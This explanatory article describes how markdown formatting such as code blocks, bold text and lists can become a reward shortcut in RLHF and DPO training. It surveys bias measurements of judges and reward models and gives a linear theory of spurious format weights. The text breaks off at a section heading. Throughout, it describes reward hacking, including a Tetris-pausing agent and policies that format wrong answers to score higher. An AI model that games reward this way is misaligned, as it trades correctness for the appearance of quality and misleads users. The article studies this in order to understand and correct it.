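# Formatting as a Reward Shortcut: How Code Blocks and Markdown Can Take Over a Model's Answers in Training

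## What does it mean for formatting to be a reward shortcut?

Developers build a chat model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In the second stage, called post-training, developers adjust the model to give the kind of answers people want. This requires a measure of which answers are good, usually a number called the reward, and training makes answers with a high reward more likely. Most chat models write in markdown, which uses plain-text marks for headings, bold text, lists and code. Formatting is a reward shortcut when these marks raise the reward by themselves, so that a model can increase its reward by adding headings to a bad answer instead of correcting it.

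Suppose a model is asked how many days February had in 1900 in the Gregorian calendar. A plain answer is "It had 28 days, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400." A formatted answer has the heading "Result", then "February 1900: 29 days" in a code block (text between markdown fences, which displays as computer code), then the heading "Reasoning" and an explanation that 1900 is divisible by 4. The formatted answer is wrong, and its code block contains no code. Which answer a trained scorer would pick depends on the examples it was trained on, including how often formatting and quality went together in them.

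*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) contains a less artificial pair of answers, to a prompt asking for the fastest way to become an electrician in the United States. The better answer is a short paragraph that says to finish high school, complete an apprenticeship of four to five years, and pass the journeyman exam. The worse one is a long numbered list with sub-points that suggests, among other things, a degree in electrical engineering. According to the paper, a scorer overly sensitive to formatting might choose the list. The pair illustrates this risk but doesn't measure it.

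### From comparisons to rewards

Both examples are preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt, one labeled "preferred" and the other "rejected". Either people or a judge supply the labels. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong.

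From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns $\Delta$, the difference between the two scores, into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the labels in the data. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, stresses that only the difference counts and that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty and everything else that made an answer better. A reward model might, for example, add 1.0 for a correct answer and 1.8 for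 headings and a code block. The correct but plain answer about February would then score 1.0 and the wrong but formatted one 1.8, so the formula would give the correct answer a probability of $\sigma(-0.8)$, about 0.31.

The model that writes the answers is the policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over possible answers. In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models are only reliable near the kind of text they learned from, so developers usually add a cost for drifting away from a reference model, in most cases the policy as it stood before this stage. Lambert gives the standard objective, which in the notation used here is:

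$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. It does not distinguish a change in facts from a change in bullet points. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves it less free to follow the reward.

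Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which depends on the policy's own probabilities. Training then raises the probability of preferred answers compared with rejected ones, both measured relative to the reference model. Any feature that distinguishes preferred from rejected answers, including layout, therefore affects the policy directly.

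Some tasks don't need preferences because they can use a verifiable reward, which a program computes by, for example, comparing a result with a known answer or running a test. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) explains that these rewards are used because programs can check mathematics and code automatically, while human preference labels are expensive. A program that compares the stated number of days with 28 would give the plain answer about February a reward of 1 and the formatted one a reward of 0.

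### When a feature counts as a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from broader research on neural networks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position, which identified the training pictures as reliably as shape did.

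The same paper describes reward hacking in reinforcement learning as a related failure and gives the example of an algorithm that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. In post-training, a shortcut is a feature that earns reward even though the designers didn't intend to reward it.

Such a feature can stay hidden for a long time. The imaginary reward model described earlier gives 1.0 for correctness and 1.8 for formatting. It assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.94 when only that answer is formatted, and 0.73 when both answers have the same layout and only correctness differs. On a test set made of such pairs, the model would look competent. The problem appears only when a plain correct answer is compared with a formatted wrong one, where the correct answer's probability falls to 0.31.

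RM-Bench, a test for reward models, is based on this idea. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) says that a language model rewrites detailed markdown answers in two plainer styles, one short and one detailed but without markup. The test pairs each style of the better answer with each style of the worse answer, giving nine combinations. A reward model that scores content does well on all nine, while one that relies on length or markdown does well when the better answer is the more elaborate one and badly when it is the plainer one. The test only partly separates length from markup. Of the three combinations in which the better answer has the plainer style, only the one that compares detailed plain text with detailed markdown isolates the effect of markup.

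### Three reasons for the same code block

A code block can also be there for a good reason, and on the page it looks the same.

A code block may help the reader. Someone who asks for a terminal command wants to copy it exactly, and the block preserves the spacing and shows where the command starts and stops. Bold text has a similar use. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats bold as a possible bias but also notes that models often use it to emphasize important points. Lambert goes further and objects to dismissing preference training as "just style transfer", because style and information are hard to separate.

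A task may require specific formatting. For example, a program might grade a coding exercise by extracting the text between the code fences, running it and checking the output. A correct function in the middle of a paragraph would get no reward, because the program would find no code to run. The requirement can also be in the prompt. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. A lovely poem that ignores this condition still fails part of the task. Requests for a table or a list work the same way.

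And sometimes the block adds nothing and earns reward anyway, as it would for the answer about February. Only here is it a shortcut.

A rough way to tell these cases apart is to remove the formatting and keep the words. The reader who wanted the terminal command is then worse off, and the grading program can't find any code to run. The answer about February gets a lower score, but it is as wrong as it was before.

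In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) state much the same idea as a formal assumption. They divide the features of an answer into causal ones, which make it useful, and spurious ones, which correlate with the labels in the training data for reasons that may not hold later. Their examples of surface attributes include formatting, length, politeness and agreement with the user. They assume that changing the spurious features while holding the causal ones fixed leaves human preferences the same. That seems right for the calendar question but is false for the terminal command, so a code block is spurious on some prompts and causal on others. A reward model that applied the same bonus or penalty to code blocks everywhere would be wrong about one of the two groups.

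Many real answers fall in between. Lambert prints two answers to a question about what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, both from Tülu 3, a family of open models. The version trained only with instruction tuning (training on example answers) wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version that was then trained with DPO wrote a numbered list with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Lambert finds similar information in both. A student revising for an exam may well want the lists, while someone who hoped to see how the ideas connect gets less from them. A reader can't tell from the text whether the model used lists because they help readers or because they scored well in training, and both could be true.

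### Where the reward for formatting enters

Training can reward markup through the human labels, the learned reward model, the judge's prompt or an explicit formatting bonus.

Annotators in a hurry may choose the answer that looks better organized. Lambert lists formatting habits among the known biases of preference data and considers them easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy, the habit of flattering or over-agreeing with the user. But users don't always prefer longer, more formatted answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set of counterexamples from Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models. In each pair, the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the chosen one and had at least as much markdown. The test set excludes questions about code.

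Formatting can also predict the labels even when no annotator is biased toward it. If the stronger of two models happens to write more headings, careful annotators will mostly choose answers with headings because those answers have better content.

The reward model then adds errors of its own. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found preferences for formatting in people, in GPT-4 and in several reward models. It points out that a small group of annotators stands in for the real users, and that the reward model only approximates those annotators. The reward model also has to score answers to prompts that no annotator saw. If annotators rightly favoured numbered steps in recipes, it may favour them in answers to calendar questions too, which the annotators never judged. Under DPO, the policy itself can overextend a preference in the same way.

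How much a judge rewards formatting depends heavily on its instructions. Asking a judge which answer is "clearer and better organized" comes close to asking it to favor headings. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, GPT-4 rated each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average of the ratings determined the label. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in this dataset than in others and suggest the separate ratings as a possible reason. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the judge's instructions.

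An explicit format bonus is easy to identify because a designer wrote it into the reward. For example, the reward might be 1 for a correct result plus 0.1 for putting the code between fences. The designer may have a good reason for the bonus, such as a grading program that can only read fenced code. Under this reward, a wrong answer earns 0.1 if its code is fenced and 0 if it isn't.

One model can pass through several of these. By Lambert's account, Tülu 3 went through instruction tuning on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. The last stage for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. If such a model puts needless code blocks in its answers, an engineer cannot tell from the output which stage caused them.

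### Why markup is a likely shortcut

Markup is very easy to detect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures bold text by counting double asterisks. Checking the answer about February, by contrast, requires a rule about century years, and the next prompt will require different knowledge. Markup seems just as easy to detect inside reward models. For *SteerRM* (2026), researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, and found one feature that responded to double asterisks in texts as different as a staff introduction and a house advertisement. Formatting features were in early layers and transferred well between reward models. Models varied in how much their scores relied on these features.

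Training tends to favour cues of this sort. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network trained with the usual loss function for classifiers tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimization methods also tend to produce simple functions. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to labels is a classification problem with the same kind of loss, so the argument should apply here too. However, most of their evidence comes from images, and which cues are easy to learn depends on the network. A convolutional network, whose design makes position hard to use, could not have taken the shortcut with the stars and moons.

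Markup is also easy for the policy to produce. A heading takes only a few tokens and requires no knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues observe that changing the format of an answer is usually easier than improving its quality. A policy that cannot solve a problem can still put its guess in a code block. The KL penalty does little to prevent this if the reference model already formats many of its answers, because formatting the rest is then a small change.

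Finally, a policy can add markup to its response to almost any prompt. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize particular hospitals, for instance by a metal token visible in their X-ray scans, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. The detector could use the token only when a scan showed one, whereas a policy writes the text that the reward model will score, so it can add a heading to the answer to a calendar question or to a letter of condolence.

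## Do people, reward models and AI judges prefer formatted answers?

Markup can become a shortcut only if the people or models that score the answers reward it. The simplest check is to count markup in existing preference data, as Zhang and colleagues did for votes by Arena users and labels by GPT-4. Both favored answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and GPT-4 usually did so more strongly. GPT-4 also favored answers with emojis and links, which people did not. But the preferred answers also differed from the rejected ones in other ways, such as length. They averaged 192 words against 160 in the Arena data and 325 against 239 in GPT-4's labels, so the counts alone can't show whether the formatting itself was preferred.

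### The matched-pair test

A matched pair avoids this problem by using two versions of one answer with the same content, one with the format cue and one without. Researchers show both versions to a scorer for many prompts and record how often the formatted version wins, counting a tie as half a win. If the scorer ignores the cue, the formatted version's win rate should be near 50%.

For their matched pairs, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from Arena and had seven small open models answer them. They then picked out answers that contained a particular pattern, such as bold text, and removed the pattern. This gave them 200 pairs for each of six patterns. These are the win rates of the formatted version for bold text and lists:

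| Scorer | Type | Bold | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | judge | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| ArmoRM | reward model with separate scores for several qualities | 98% | 50.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | model that compares two answers directly | 97% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | judge trained for the purpose | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Bradley–Terry reward model | 77.5% | 84% |
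| Zephyr | DPO policy used as a scorer | 37.5% | 50% |

Six of the seven scorers favored bold text, while Zephyr favored the plain version. In 95 of 100 tests with 200 pairs each, a scorer with no preference would choose the bold version in about 43% to 57% of pairs, so Zephyr's result is probably not due to chance. Zephyr learned from a version of UltraFeedback, the dataset with the weaker format biases.

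A scorer can also have one format bias without another. ArmoRM nearly always chose bold text but showed no preference on lists, and it chose answers with links only 27% of the time. OffsetBias-RM, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, chose bold text less often than FsfairX did but chose lists more often. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the numbers are mainly useful for showing how much scorers can differ.

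A matched-pair win rate measures how consistently a scorer favors the cue, not how much the cue adds to the score. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for bold text and 1.0 for a correct answer. Only the bold text differs within a matched pair, so the bold version wins every time, but a wrong answer in bold would still lose to a correct one in plain text. If the bonus for bold were 1.8, as in the earlier example about February, the bold version would still win 100% of matched pairs, but the wrong answer in bold would now beat the correct one in plain text.

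To tell these cases apart, researchers need either the size of the score difference or a second test with conflict pairs, each made up of a better plain answer and a worse formatted one. Zhang and colleagues describe examples where bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content.

### Why RATE rewrites an answer twice

Bold text is easy to remove, because deleting the asterisks leaves every word in place. Lists are harder to remove, because a list without its bullets may be a string of fragments, and a scorer that marks it down could be responding to the bad prose rather than to the missing bullets. A language model can rewrite the list as a paragraph, but it will probably change other things as well, such as spelling, tone or length.

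Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each answer twice. Take an answer $y$ in prose. A language model first rewrites it as a list, $y'$, with the instruction to change nothing else. It then rewrites $y'$ as prose again, which gives $y''$. The method drops the original from the comparison and calculates

$$\delta = r(x,y') - r(x,y'')$$

The language model has now rewritten both texts, so both should contain its unrequested changes. If these changes add the same amount to both scores on average, they cancel in the subtraction, and the average of $\delta$ over many answers is the effect of the list. For an answer that starts out as a list, the rewrites go in the opposite order.

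An experiment with film reviews shows why the second rewrite is necessary. The researchers estimated how a reward model's score depends on whether a review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, beginning with "It", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the spelling without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with "It", the score stayed at −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

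The proof that RATE works assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the feature under study. For example, the language model should be as likely to fix a typo when it writes a list as when it writes prose, and the fix should change the score by the same amount in both. The first assumption is doubtful for lists. Prose needs connecting words that a list can leave out, so $y'$ and $y''$ may differ in length and in how clearly they relate one point to the next. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, and they judge it by reading the results.

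They also point out that adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. Zhang and colleagues tested only removal. Their pairs came from answers in which a model had used bold text, perhaps because it suited the answer, so the results may not apply to answers that were plain from the start.

### A study in which people liked lists too

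In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to compare models with people on the same pairs of answers. They took 100 single-sentence English questions from Arena and used GPT-4o to write a prose version and a list version of each answer. In their example, the benefits of exercise include "better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood" in the prose version, and the list version has the same benefits as three numbered points. They used similar sets of pairs to test length, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

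Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored the answers. The reward models ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Three people also compared the answers in each pair, and the researchers used the majority's choice.

The paper reports that models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the longer version in pairs that tested length. The preference for lists may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured.

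The difference between 65.5% and 89.5% doesn't necessarily mean that training amplified the preference for lists, because the two figures come from different kinds of comparison. The answers in the training pairs also differed in content, which could outweigh the layout. In the matched pairs the content was nearly the same, so even a mild preference for lists could decide the result. Human preferences also correlated substantially more with lists in the matched pairs than in the training data.

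The same study also has evidence that the preference for lists is largely legitimate. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. In a later experiment, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured 12.6% disagreement on lists before any correction and found that the reward models chose lists as often as people did. When they tried to train the bias away, agreement on lists fell slightly. If reward models are supposed to predict what people like, their average preference for lists seems about right here.

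### Does an average preference justify a list every time?

A scorer can agree with people on most list pairs without recognizing when a list is appropriate. Suppose people chose the list in 89.5% of the pairs, the figure reported for the models. A scorer that always chose the list would then disagree with them on only 10.5% of the pairs, which is less than the reward models did. A scorer that chose lists at random, but equally often, would disagree on

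$$2 \times 0.895 \times 0.105 \approx 18.8\%$$

of the pairs. The reported 12.6% and 15% fall between these two values. So the low disagreement could mostly be a result of both sides liking lists, and it is weak evidence that reward models can identify the questions for which prose is better. With 100 questions, there would be only about ten such cases to test them on.

The result also may not hold for other types of question. A one-sentence question about the benefits of exercise has several parallel answers that fit naturally into a list. People who choose a list there may not want one in an argument where each step depends on the one before. Bharadwaj and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn English queries as a limitation.

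Exceptions to a formatting preference matter in training. If people prefer lists on nine questions out of ten, and a reward model learns this as a fixed bonus for lists on every prompt, the policy gets the highest reward by always writing a list. Its format rate, the share of its answers that contain the cue, rises to 100%, and one answer in ten is worse than it would have been without a list.

### How Arena separates style from model strength

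Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has far more human votes than any of these experiments. But its users compare whatever two models happened to write, so the pairs are not matched, and the site uses a regression to estimate the effect of style. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group then behind the site, introduced this adjustment, called style control.

The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula and gives each model a single strength, $\beta$. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two answers:

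$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Each $z_k$ is a normalized version of $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, where $f$ is the answer's length in tokens or its number of headings, lists or bold passages. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths $\beta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together from the votes.

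Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit increase in the normalized difference in length goes with about 28% higher odds of winning, and the same increase for lists goes with about 3%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent advantage of lists disappears when length is included.

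After the regression adjusted for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These coefficients don't isolate causal effects, and LMSYS describes the analysis as observational. For example, an answer with step-by-step reasoning may be both longer and more accurate, so the length coefficient could include the effect of the reasoning. The regression also uses one coefficient per feature for all prompts, so a small positive value for lists could be the average of a clear benefit on some questions and harm on others.

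Arena still uses style control, and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to showing the ranking without style control by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections unrelated to formatting, for votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. They adjust for the advantage of the answer on the left and of models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier answers in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that also controls for length and markdown, as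 well as for loading time.

### Judges tested in 2026

Language models acting as judges differ widely in how strongly they favor markdown. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The judges could call a tie, which was the correct verdict. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means that markdown always wins. The score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Soumik included pairs with the positions reversed, so a habit of choosing the first answer can't explain the scores.

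Two people also judged 30 of these pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Soumik concludes that the judges' preference is a bias and does not come from better readability. With 30 pairs, however, the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, which is well below a judge at 97% but not clearly below one at 73%. The people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues liked lists much more than these two annotators liked markdown, but the studies used different questions and kinds of formatting, and two annotators may have unusual tastes. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

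Even a single judge's preference for formatting can depend on the text. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports a test in which three judges compared a factual answer with the same answer preceded by one markdown bullet, and chose the more faithful version. How often they chose the bulleted version depended on the answer's length. A bias measured on one-line answers may therefore be a poor predictor of a judge's behavior on full-page ones. The versions also appeared in a fixed order, so a preference for one position could have affected the score.

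### Code blocks

None of these measurements isolates code blocks. Zhang and colleagues did not include them in their six patterns, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested lists, LMSYS left code blocks out of its regression, and Soumik says the study did not measure them.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) includes code blocks in its analysis of human votes on Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena. The regression adjusts for which models wrote the answers and for the other formatting features. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in bold text is associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning, and the same increase for lists is associated with 6.6% higher odds. For code blocks, the estimate is 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8% to 4.5%, so the data are compatible with no effect. Adjusting for formatting as a whole made little difference to the ranking. Model ratings with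 and without the adjustment had a correlation of 0.985, although some models changed places.

The result for bold text looks different from Arena's, where bold had the smallest of the four coefficients. The two sites differ in language, voters, models and regressions, and any of these could explain the difference.

The estimate near zero for code blocks is also an average over all prompts. Voters may like a code block around a terminal command and dislike one around a date, and these effects could cancel out. There may also be few informative votes, because when a user asks for code, both models usually put it in a block, so their answers differ little in this respect. Including interactions between features did not make the regression any better at classifying votes. The largest interaction was between headings and code blocks, which together had 7.1% lower odds than their separate effects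 would predict.

These are also votes by people, and the table of seven scorers shows that reward models can differ widely in how they treat the same format cue. To find out whether a particular reward model would favor the February answer for its code block, a developer has to test that model, using separate sets of matched pairs for programming questions and for all other questions.

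## What does a model learn when every preferred answer is formatted?

Suppose that in a set of preference pairs, every preferred answer has a code block and no rejected answer does. The developers want the model to learn the rule "choose the answer with the better content". If the labels are accurate, that rule fits every pair, but so does "choose the answer with the code block", and the pairs contain no evidence of which rule the developers meant.

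Labels usually contain mistakes. If annotators chose the answer with worse content in 20% of the pairs, a rule that picks the better content matches only 80% of the labels, while a rule that picks the answer with a code block still matches all of them. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favors the code-block rule.

The same thing happens with images. In the Colored MNIST task, a network has to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that classifies perfectly by shape can match only 75% of them. Each digit is also colored red or green, and the color matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports a test accuracy of 23.7% after ordinary training, compared with 73.0% for a network given only gray images. Color predicted the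 training labels better than shape did, so relying on it improved training accuracy even though it lowered test accuracy.

### Content weights and format weights

Moya and colleagues work out how much DPO relies on such a cue. They represent each answer as a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, that describes its content (which they call causal features) and its spurious features. The policy has one weight per feature, given by $\theta$, and the probability of an answer is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$.

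For each pair, $\Delta\phi$ is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. If $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since the reference model, the DPO loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma(z), \qquad z=\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$$

The margin $z$ is positive when training has moved the policy toward the preferred answer. The loss is that of logistic regression on feature differences. A reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features has the same loss with $\beta=1$, so the results also apply to it.

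A step of gradient descent on one pair changes the weights in proportion to

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

If the preferred answer has a code block and the rejected one doesn't, the step raises the format weight. The factor $1-\sigma(z)$ scales each step. It is 0.5 when training starts and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy already gets right have less influence. At the start, the average step is proportional to $\mu$, the mean of $\Delta\phi$ over all pairs. If preferred answers have more markup on average, the format weight rises from the first step.

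It could still fall back later. To find out where it ends up, Moya and colleagues replace the curve $1-\sigma(z)$ with a straight line, $\tfrac12-\tfrac z4$, which is accurate for small margins. The average step is then zero when

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top\big]$$

Each entry of the matrix $\Sigma$ is the average product of two feature differences. $\Sigma$ is like a covariance matrix, except that the means are not subtracted first.

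A least-squares problem with a target margin of 2 for every pair gives the same equation, so the linearized version of DPO picks the weights that bring the margins as close to 2 as possible. Changing $\beta$ scales all the weights by the same factor (halving it doubles them) and leaves the margins the same.

### A worked example

This example has one content feature, one format feature and $\beta=1$. The preferred answer has better content in 80% of the pairs (a difference of +1) and worse content in 20% (a difference of −1), so the mean content difference is $m=0.6$. The format difference is 1 in a share $p$ of the pairs, where only the preferred answer has a code block, and 0 in the rest. Formatting is independent of content.

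With content weight $a$ and format weight $b$, the matrix equation becomes

$$a+mp\,b=2m, \qquad mp\,a+p\,b=2p$$

Dividing the second equation by $p$ gives $b=2-ma$. Content contributes $ma$ to the average margin, and the format weight makes up the rest of the 2. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$a=\frac{2m(1-p)}{1-pm^2}, \qquad b=\frac{2(1-m^2)}{1-pm^2}$$

The last column of the table applies these weights to a conflict pair.

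| Share of pairs with the cue | Content weight | Format weight | Probability that the better plain answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 1.56 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.48 |

When the preferred answer in every pair is formatted, the format weight alone puts every margin at exactly 2. The content weight is therefore zero, even though content matches 80% of the labels.

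More surprisingly, the last row shows that a cue in 1% of the pairs still gets more weight than content. The formatted answer always wins in those pairs, and the other 99% don't affect the format weight because their format difference is zero. This fits an experiment, described in a later section, in which a model became biased even though less than 1% of the data was biased.

A cue that is rare in the training data can become common in the policy's answers. In this model, a format weight of 1.28 multiplies the odds of an answer's formatted version over its plain version by $e^{1.28}\approx 3.6$. If the reference model formatted 20% of its answers, the trained policy would format about 47%. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight would be 12.8, and the policy would format practically all of its answers.

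### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Moya and colleagues trace the format weight to two channels. Mean bias means that preferred answers have the cue more often than rejected ones. Correlation leakage means that format differences and content differences vary together, so some of the weight that belongs to content ends up on formatting. Their general solution has one term for each channel, and in the example these are

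$$b=\underbrace{\frac{2}{1-pm^2}}_{\text{mean bias}}-\underbrace{\frac{2m^2}{1-pm^2}}_{\text{correlation leakage}}$$

At $p=0.5$ this is 2.44 minus 0.88. Leakage lowers the format weight here because content has already raised the margin of most formatted pairs. The leakage term isn't zero even though formatting and content are independent, because the theory uses average products. The average product of two independent differences is the product of their means, $mp$, which is zero only if one of the means is zero.

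If the labels are accurate, $m=1$ and the two terms cancel. As long as some pairs lack the cue, content alone then gives every pair a margin of 2, and formatting gets no weight. So in this example, the linearized theory predicts the shortcut only when there are errors in the content labels as well as a formatting cue. Moya and colleagues allow for such cancellations by saying that the format weight is "generically" nonzero.

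If the labels are accurate and every pair has the cue, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and their theorem doesn't apply. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit equally well, which is the ambiguity described at the start of this section. Gradient descent from zero would give each feature a weight of 1, because it changes both weights by the same amount at every step.

Leakage can also create a shortcut by itself. Suppose the formatted answer wins half the time. When it wins, its content is better by 0.5, and when the plain answer wins, its content is better by 1.5. A content weight of 2 and a format weight of 1 bring every margin to 2:

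$$0.5\times 2+1=2, \qquad 1.5\times 2-1=2$$

Preferred and rejected answers are formatted equally often, yet the model gives formatting half as much weight as content. An engineer who only counted how often formatted answers won would see a 50% win rate and notice no problem.

### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

The solution depends only on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which are averages over the distribution the pairs come from. A larger dataset makes the estimates of these averages less noisy, and the weights settle on the values in the table. A million more pairs from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the format weight, 1.56. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original theory, repeats that both channels depend only on the training distribution.

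Whether the weight does any harm depends on where developers use the model. Moya and colleagues split the shortfall in performance after training into an estimation term, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift term, which doesn't. If the content statistics stay the same, the change in the training objective between the old data and the new is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{\text{new}}-\mu_s^{\text{train}}\big)$$

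where $s$ marks the spurious features. If formatting goes with the better answer as often as it did in training, the change is zero and the shortcut is harmless. In the example with $p=0.5$, content contributes 0.44 to the average margin and formatting 0.78. Suppose that on new prompts the code block appears on the worse answer in half of the pairs and never on the better one. The average margin then falls from 1.22 to −0.34, so on average the model favors the worse answer.

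Moya and colleagues tested these predictions in three settings. In linear models with five content features and five spurious ones, the weights learned for the spurious features matched the formula, and the error under a changed distribution stopped falling as the dataset grew. They then trained a small neural network on mixtures of these features, so that content and spurious features no longer had separate inputs. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network chose the better answer only about 25% of the time, and more training data didn't help.

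The third test used a language model that compared hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Lobby size, building age and three other attributes correlated with quality in the training pairs but didn't affect it. After standard DPO, the model was right on 92.25% of pairs like those in training, 74.00% when the irrelevant attributes no longer predicted quality, and 64.20% when the correlation was reversed. The model must have learned something about price, distance and rating, or it would have scored below 50% in the last condition. The experiment supports the theory in a language model, but the model had to read lobby size in the text, and a code block may be easier to detect.

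In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Moya and colleagues write that more data doesn't fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes. Adding ties, covered later, is one such change.

### What the exact loss does

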